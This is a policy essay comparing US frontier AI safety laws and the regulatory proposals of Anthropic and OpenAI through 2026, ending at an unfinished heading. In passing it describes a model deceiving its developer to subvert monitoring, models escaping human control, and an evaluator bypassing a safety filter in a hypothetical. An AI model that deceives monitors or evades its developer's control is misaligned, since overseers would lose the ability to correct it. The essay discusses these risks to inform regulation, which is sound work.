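# What AI laboratories and venture investors want from regulation, and why frontier developers disagree about binding rules

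## The parties, the kinds of rule and the first open split

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a handful of American companies do this, and since 2023 legislators have been drafting laws specifically for them. Legislators worry that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack without supervision, or escape its developer's control. The developers have lobbied over these laws, and so have the venture capital firms that fund much of the AI industry. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or an enforcer. Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law, so the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

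### The parties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, work almost entirely on AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft are large technology companies, and frontier models are just one line of their business. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is Elon Musk's company.

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young companies and makes its money if a few of them grow very large. The one most active in AI politics is Andreessen Horowitz ("a16z"), which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded. In late 2023 it announced that it would start donating to members of Congress who shared its view of technology. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* quoted Horowitz describing the firm as "non-partisan, one-issue voters". Y Combinator gives very young startups a small investment and a few months of coaching in return for a share of the company. It has also taken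 positions on AI bills, as have individual investors such as Vinod Khosla.

The two groups overlap. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor at the time of the Axios report. Khosla's firm also held a stake in OpenAI and pressed for Sam Altman's return when the board dismissed him as chief executive. An investor with shares in a frontier developer has some reason to care about that developer's costs, whatever else it owns.

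### From voluntary commitments to blocking power

Proposals for regulating frontier AI differ mostly in how much they let outsiders find out about a developer and what those outsiders can then do. They can be roughly ranked by how far they go on both.

A voluntary commitment is the weakest kind of rule. A developer publishes a safety policy or promises to test its models, and nobody can fine it for stopping. A transparency law is stronger, because it requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it does not restrict which models they may release. A mandatory audit adds an independent body that checks whether the developer complies with the law and its own published procedures. Pre-release testing, the next step up, assesses a model's dangerous capabilities before users can have it. Blocking power is the strongest kind of rule and gives government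 the legal authority to stop or reverse a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for both pre-release testing and blocking power in June 2026, on the model of the agency that certifies aircraft.

Auditors examine the company, while testers examine the model. A developer could therefore pass an audit by following a weak safety policy to the letter. Even a developer with flawless records could have trained a model that gives useful help with a weapon.

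Liability, meaning who pays after harm has happened, is a separate question. A legislature can attach it to any rung of the ladder or leave existing liability law unchanged, and the three state laws mostly leave it unchanged. New York and Illinois expressly create no private right to sue over violations. All three laws preserve duties and remedies under other law, so an injured person keeps any claim that other law already provides.

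Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, is also separate, because it determines who writes the rule, not how strong the rule is. States can likewise preempt their cities' laws, and California and Illinois have both done so for frontier AI. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, but AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication by June 2026 that the White House had sued a state under it.

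### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York and Illinois then copied much of its text, including the definition of "catastrophic risk", on which the other provisions depend. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading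 the control of its developer or user. Harms such as discrimination or fraud by a person using a chatbot fall outside all three laws.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Like most of the heavier duties in all three states, this one applies only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation) and $500 million in yearly revenue. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company largely decides what to write on each topic, but once the framework is public, failing to follow it is a violation.

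SB 53 takes the voluntary safety policies that the leading developers already had and makes them enforceable, but it doesn't settle how much developers must commit to in them. A developer can also weaken its policy later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature said it acted because some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", a criticism of their disclosure rather than their safety measures.

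The remaining duties are about providing information. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must describe how it uses third parties, but SB 53 does not require it to hire any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, but a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring also counts, even without harm, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers may not retaliate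 against employees who report dangers, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to it, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

New York's law started out considerably stronger. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the RAISE Act would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with the developer rather than the state judging the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but attached a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without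 adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the operative text with text very similar to SB 53 and removed the prohibition on release. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

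The amended act is still not an exact copy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file that names its owners. The office collects developers' names and addresses and charges them a share of its running costs. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no power to refuse a developer because a model is dangerous.

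Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two acts by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor's main task is to determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and disclosure duties, and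 to assess its internal controls, but the act does not require anyone to test the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
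| Ownership statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

As of early December 2026, all three laws have been enacted, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in late October, but only California's is in force. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Lawyers disagree about how consistent the laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model. The statutes support the second reading, since their definitions match almost word for word and they differ in deadlines, filings and the Illinois audit.

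Industry also pushed hardest against the audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's earlier audit requirement was dropped after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. It also describes fierce lobbying by technology companies in Illinois, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The Illinois bill still passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

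### California's SB 1047 in 2024

State laws remain among the least demanding kinds of rule, partly because of what happened to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. The fight over that bill was the first time frontier developers openly took different sides on a binding rule, though some of the companies involved have since changed their positions.

State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. As NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* summarised it, the bill would have required developers to make sure they could shut their systems down, take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, and file a statement of compliance with the Attorney General, or potentially face lawsuits and civil penalties. The duty of care set SB 1047 apart from a pure disclosure law, which a company could obey by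 disclosing everything and still release a recklessly unsafe model.

The bill still stopped well short of blocking power. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported it, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it had no licensing regime and did not require an agency's permission to train a model.

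Anthropic's position changed during the summer. In a letter headed "Support If Amended", it declined to support the bill in its existing form, but called the bill's core aims worthy and proposed a list of substantial changes. The legislature adopted many of them and left out many others. On 21 August 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". The letter reads more like a narrowly positive cost-benefit judgement than the endorsement people often call it, and Anthropic did not use it to ask for anything stronger.

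OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day, with the word "OPPOSE" in the subject line (OpenAI, 2024). The letter supported federal rules, and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued in it that a "clear federal framework" would do more than state law to keep the United States ahead of China. He also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). If that is a fair reading, OpenAI's stated objection was that the state was making the rules instead of Congress. That objection is hard to distinguish from opposition to the rules themselves when no federal bill is close to passing.

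Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters expressing concerns. According to ThePrint, Meta objected that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment. Three frontier developers were resisting the bill, but Musk, who owned another, posted on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass it.

Among investors, Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, and Y Combinator circulated a letter opposing it, which startup founders signed. Both objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. NDTV reported that startups and venture capitalists also had a broader complaint, that the bill went too far for a technology still at an early stage.

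The bill passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over the vetoed bill.

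### The common summary

In 2024, the laboratories' positions fit poorly with the common description of the dispute, in which laboratories want clear rules that apply to everyone and investors want no rules at all. One company gave a bill lukewarm approval and three others resisted it. The description fit better by 2026. Anthropic counts itself among the supporters of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists all three among the laws that OpenAI has supported. Their support does not show that the description also fits Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

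The claim about investors is also doubtful. In 2023, General Catalyst and other venture firms backed a set of voluntary AI guidelines, and Marc Andreessen publicly responded, "Absolutely not". Even a16z supports some regulation. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) sets out the firm's view that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Whether frontier developers would then have any special duties depends on what a16z wants Congress to pass.

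## Anthropic's case for testing by law and a power to stop releases

Anthropic spent 2025 campaigning for transparency laws. In June 2026 it went further and asked for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and a legal power for government to block or reverse their release. Amodei made the argument in an essay, and the company published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside it.

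### Why Anthropic first asked only for transparency

Amodei begins *Policy on the AI Exponential* by arguing that AI advances much faster than Congress, which can take several years to act. By June 2026, models were writing most of the big AI companies' software, though four years earlier they could barely program. Legislators who wait until a danger is obvious will therefore probably be late, but if they act early, they have to guess what the danger will look like. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei saw a high risk that they would guess badly.

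By then, Anthropic thought that future models might help people make biological weapons, or might act on their own in ways that threatened humanity. It did not know what form these risks would take, how best to test for them, or what would reduce them. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, which is a reason to wait. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Since that is a reason not to wait, the two arguments together don't settle when to legislate.

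Amodei's more persuasive evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that when the company gave itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, unimportant items were very likely to take up 95% of the compliance work while the list missed some of the biggest risks. (The 95% seems illustrative.) A statute is much harder to amend than a company's own policy, and Amodei gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

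Amodei favored starting with transparency partly because legislators could later use what developers disclosed to write precise laws. He also gives a political reason. Most policymakers saw AI as much like the latest consumer app, and transparency "felt like all that was possible". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and international rules up to June 2026, supports him on the politics. It reports that the most demanding state bills failed, and that the ones that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

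### What changed in 2026

Amodei's main new evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He thinks it showed that frontier models can threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, and he concludes that "the risks are clearly here".

This evidence concerns cybersecurity, one of the four dangers that Anthropic wants the law to cover. Amodei is more tentative about the others. He believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". In 2024 he wanted risks to become definite before the law targeted them, and by that standard the case for binding rules is much stronger for hacking than for biology. His reason for not waiting on biology is that attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders and the resulting catastrophe could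 be far worse. But that argument rests on how bad the harm would be, and he could have made it in 2024 too.

Amodei proposes to treat frontier models like aeroplanes, cars or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. President Trump had just issued an executive order creating a classified process for assessing frontier models. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary, though it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for a mandatory version. He expects that even FAA-style regulation may stop being enough, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

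### Which developers and which dangers

Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, a developer has duties only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which California's revenue test does not. A company below both financial thresholds would still be exempt, even if it trained a very large model. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train, so it suggests eventually basing the threshold on what a model can do and having the government review the criteria every year.

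The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems escaping human control, and automated research, which is included because it could speed up the other three. Unlike SB 53, the framework includes automated research and leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What a developer would have to do

A developer would test its models in each area and publish a safety framework, as the state laws require. It would also certify every year that it had followed that framework and name the officer responsible. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report that assesses the danger remaining after its safeguards. Anthropic proposes that an outsider should be able to follow most of the report's reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion. Each new model that is materially more capable than its predecessors, or has materially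 weaker safeguards, would also need a system card, a document describing the model's tests, abilities and limits.

Anthropic says self-assessment is "not enough". Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review that included any disagreements. The developer could protect trade secrets but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company has followed its own procedures.

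A developer might shop around for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government could license evaluators, rate them for rigour, assign the best ones at random, and arrange pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on one client. These are mostly suggestions rather than firm requirements. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

The security duties exist because a model that is safe to release "is not safe if it can be stolen". Developers would have to protect model weights (the trained parameters) and the systems around them from outsiders and their own staff, hire or run teams to attack their defences, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. They would also watch for unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the original's outputs.

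Anthropic's proposal would give companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which matches California's ordinary deadline but is five times as long as New York's and Illinois's. The proposed penalties look tougher than the states' because they would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue, whereas the state caps are the same for every company. Anthropic does not propose a percentage of revenue, so it is not yet clear how much tougher the penalties would be. Whistleblower protection would cover all employees and contractors, not only risk staff as in California.

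Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported this position while Trump was urging Congress to supersede state rules. Even such a federal regime would displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and complying with it would not shield a company from liability under other state law.

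In the second half of the framework, Anthropic wants government to make attacks harder wherever they come from, because hacking tools and biological know-how will spread beyond the few companies that the law would cover. Its proposals include compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, and enough funding for the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as it does now.

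### How the government could stop a model

The blocking power is the least settled part of the proposal. Amodei explicitly asks for it in his essay. The framework calls for some way to "block or deter" dangerous models, but presents the details as "possible approaches" and acknowledges that legislators might start with a lighter measure.

In the main approach, a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

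- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

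Anthropic offers several safeguards against political misuse. The law could require the agency to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself, with faster or provisional measures if a catastrophe seemed imminent. It could also limit the agency to the four listed violations, so that an official's opinion of a model's danger would not be grounds for action. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could get a quick court hearing. Legislators could choose any combination of these safeguards.

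Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly AI revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Both figures meet the law's thresholds, so the law applies. In the company's own trials, the model breaks into simulated corporate networks without help. The company adds a filter that refuses hacking requests and concludes that the remaining risk is low. Its engineers start using the model internally. The next six-monthly report has to cover the model because it is much riskier than anything the company sells. The independent evaluator reads the full report, gets past the filter in a few days, and publishes its disagreement with the company's conclusion. The company releases the model anyway, with a system card.

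The agency has its fourth violation because the evaluator found a significant risk despite the safeguards. If the legislature chose the court option, the agency sues, and a judge decides whether to restrict access. The agency might get a provisional order limiting access at once, which would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it.

If the evaluator agrees with the company, however, the agency could not overrule it under the limited-discretion option, even if the agency's own experts thought the filter was useless. The agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. Most of the system's strength therefore depends on who the evaluator is and who picks it.

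The aviation comparison also fails on timing. An airline cannot put a new aircraft design into service until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, a release goes ahead unless the agency intervenes, and no provision requires the evaluator to finish before the model reaches the public. Amodei's essay endorses "pre-release testing", but the framework clearly places only the developer's own tests before release.

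### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. A company spokesperson said that the draft "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but it was weaker than the framework in several places.

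Under the draft bill described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk that met SB 53's casualty or damage threshold and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

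The draft let evaluators certify themselves, although the framework had raised the idea of licensing them and warned about evaluator shopping. It also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so a later Congress would have to pass any stronger federal rule. Hashim credited the draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling automated research, but overall he judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, which would not let evaluators certify themselves.

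Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces a long reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. He accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds borrowed from California, promised to revise the wording on state law, and agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high "that the power never gets used when it's needed". On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the text himself and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The June framework is therefore the better guide to what Amodei has argued for, but the October draft shows how much of it can be lost when someone has to choose among the options.

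### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei's old worry that a law would require the wrong things remains relevant. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a similar concern about a federal proposal from OpenAI, arguing that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic's proposal needs many of the same methods.

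Anthropic concedes that there is no mature field of independent evaluators and that it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others, but it argues that waiting for perfect policy means "having none during a critical period". The framework's design also helps a little, since the statute would fix the four risk areas and leave the tests to developers and evaluators, who could improve them without new legislation.

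A crude test is still useful for informing people, but it is much less adequate as grounds for taking a product off the market. To do that, the agency would need to know when a risk counts as "significant", and the framework gives no measure of that. The objection therefore weakens the case for the blocking power more than the case for the disclosure and evaluation duties.

### Abuse of the blocking power

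Anthropic soon faced this problem itself when the government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* recounts. No statute of the kind Amodei wanted was in force, and officials used existing powers without an independent evaluation or any of the framework's safeguards.

The episode suggests that governments already have a version of this power, and that the practical choice is between an improvised power and one with rules. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a formal mechanism would be much better than what happened to Fable 5, but he wants it to work quickly, with the government taking a dangerous model down first and arguing in court afterwards. Cimino compared the draft's approach to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary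 dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

I see no way to avoid this trade-off, because any safeguard that slows a vindictive official also slows a conscientious one. The framework's provisional remedies are probably the best compromise available, since they let the government impose a restriction immediately, but it expires unless a judge agrees to it.

### The charge that Anthropic is racing

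On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, including a commitment to pause, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

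Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own share-offering documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites their disclosures that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that AI may "imminently" meet the company's definition of dramatically speeding up progress.

Anthropic's general reply to such critics, as a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, is that it wants "a race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, criticised this reasoning, writing that staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic can point to rivals that now support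 laws it backed earlier, but their support doesn't show whether its own models have also made the race faster.

Even if the charge is entirely fair, it is a weak argument against binding rules. If a company believes it cannot slow down alone, that is a good reason for a law that applies to all of its competitors. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, asked Anthropic both to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for legislation forcing its competitors to stop.

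The charge does, however, expose a gap in Anthropic's proposed law. A developer can use AI to build better AI for months without releasing anything, and this is the activity that most alarms the signers. The developer's risk reports would have to discuss dangerous models in internal use, but the listed remedies mostly concern deployment, such as withdrawing a finished model from customers. None clearly lets the government halt a training run, so the work could continue largely under a duty to report it.

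## OpenAI's case for mandatory national standards

OpenAI also wants Congress to pass a binding law for frontier developers. It published its plan on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's, and the two companies agree on much of what a developer should have to test, publish and report. But Anthropic wants the government to have some way to stop a release when the tests go badly, while OpenAI would leave that decision to the developer.

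### From licences to voluntary partnership

OpenAI once wanted more than that. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. This would have been a form of blocking power. The same month, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that strict oversight should cover only extremely powerful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar".

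By March 2025, OpenAI was asking for something very different. Lehane (2025), who runs the company's global affairs, responded to a White House call for comments on its planned AI strategy by proposing a federal partnership that developers could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Developers would keep the government informed about risks and new capabilities. In return they would get secure testing facilities, classified intelligence about threats and an easier route to government contracts. They would also be protected from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

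He warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow down American companies as they competed with China. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and states would find it easier to enforce their laws against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is a reason to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, but not a reason to make the national rule voluntary, since a mandatory federal law could end the patchwork just as well.

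On 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) made a similar request in a letter that was mostly about electricity supply. He asked the White House to work with Congress to preempt state laws "that focus on frontier model security and safety" for any company that partnered with CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. Newsom had signed SB 53, a law of this kind, four weeks earlier. Lehane also wanted any future federal regulation to include expiry dates and safe harbours, legal protections for companies that meet a recognised standard. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but that autumn it sought a way for developers to avoid such laws.

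### Reverse federalism

After the industry's push for preemption stalled in Congress, OpenAI turned to the states. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, an interview from shortly before Illinois's legislative session ended on 31 May 2026, Lehane called the new plan "reverse federalism". A large state would pass a frontier safety law and other large states would copy it, so that developers would follow much the same rules everywhere. Congress would then adopt those rules nationally, displacing the state versions.

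Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists won near-identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane defended the plan by arguing that California, New York and Illinois would regulate AI anyway and that only the form of their regulation was undecided.

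When states copy one another's laws, the rules become uniform, but the first state's compromises spread too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, told Politico that the company worked to weaken that law and then got New York's cut back to match it. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one party had engineered the governor's decisions. Illinois is the best evidence that OpenAI's strategy isn't purely cynical. Calvin had expected the company to lobby for an Illinois law without audits, and he was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the bill with audits included, which he thought looked like "a deliberate reset".

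OpenAI still wanted limits on what states could add. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed three essential elements for state laws: incident reports, independent audits, and a published safety framework with risk assessments. Lehane warned against "mission creep", meaning states managing major national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews. He wanted federal experts with access to classified information to do that work.

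In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasted OpenAI's strategy with a super PAC that seeks to preempt state AI laws and whose funders include Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI had already said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that Brockman donates in a personal capacity and that no outside political group represents the company.

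### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the federal law that reverse federalism is meant to produce. The company now wants mandatory duties, and it describes the three state laws as "the foundation" for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, secure the weights of unreleased models, and protect whistleblowers. They would face penalties if they didn't comply.

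The largest addition to state law is a compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would conduct these evaluations once it had permanent legal status, more money, specialist staff and access to classified computers. It would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the finished product. It could recommend changes, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

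OpenAI chose CAISI partly because it is a civilian scientific body. The White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating frontier risks, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out.

Two kinds of outside review would supplement the government's. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor once a year to check its compliance, much as Illinois requires. CAISI-certified assessors would also periodically examine the technology itself, starting with internal monitoring, security, highly capable models used internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. These technical assessments matter because an evaluation before public release cannot cover a model that the company never releases.

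In the earlier example, an outsider got past the filter on a company's hacking model in a few days. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test that model before release, which Anthropic's framework does not guarantee. If CAISI gets past the filter and recommends a better one, the company can still release the model after publishing the finding and stating that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If CAISI is busy with two other models and runs out of time, the company can release its model with no government finding to publish. OpenAI's plan is therefore stronger than Anthropic's on the timing of outside tests but much weaker on their consequences.

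### Where the blueprint would bind

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) describes the CAISI evaluation as closer to advisory than mandatory. An evaluator that cannot withhold permission works like a well-funded government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The developer would risk embarrassment before release and perhaps a lawsuit afterwards. Khan thinks that combination is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one.

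As Khan acknowledges, OpenAI's design has the advantage that no single government censor stands between a company and its users. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5, about a week after the blueprint came out, made the worry about such a censor more concrete. The deadline also has a sensible purpose, since without one an underfunded agency could hold up every release by being slow. But the blueprint lets a model out automatically if CAISI misses the deadline, so the evaluation would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead. This seems clearly better, because it would still stop the agency from delaying a release forever.

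Government purchasing might put more pressure on developers. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from running frontier systems on government computers unless those systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that took advantage of a missed deadline could lose government customers for a while. Khan considers this one of the plan's more enforceable parts because the government already controls what it buys, but it depends on someone first creating the recognised evaluation.

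#### Undefined terms and missing methods

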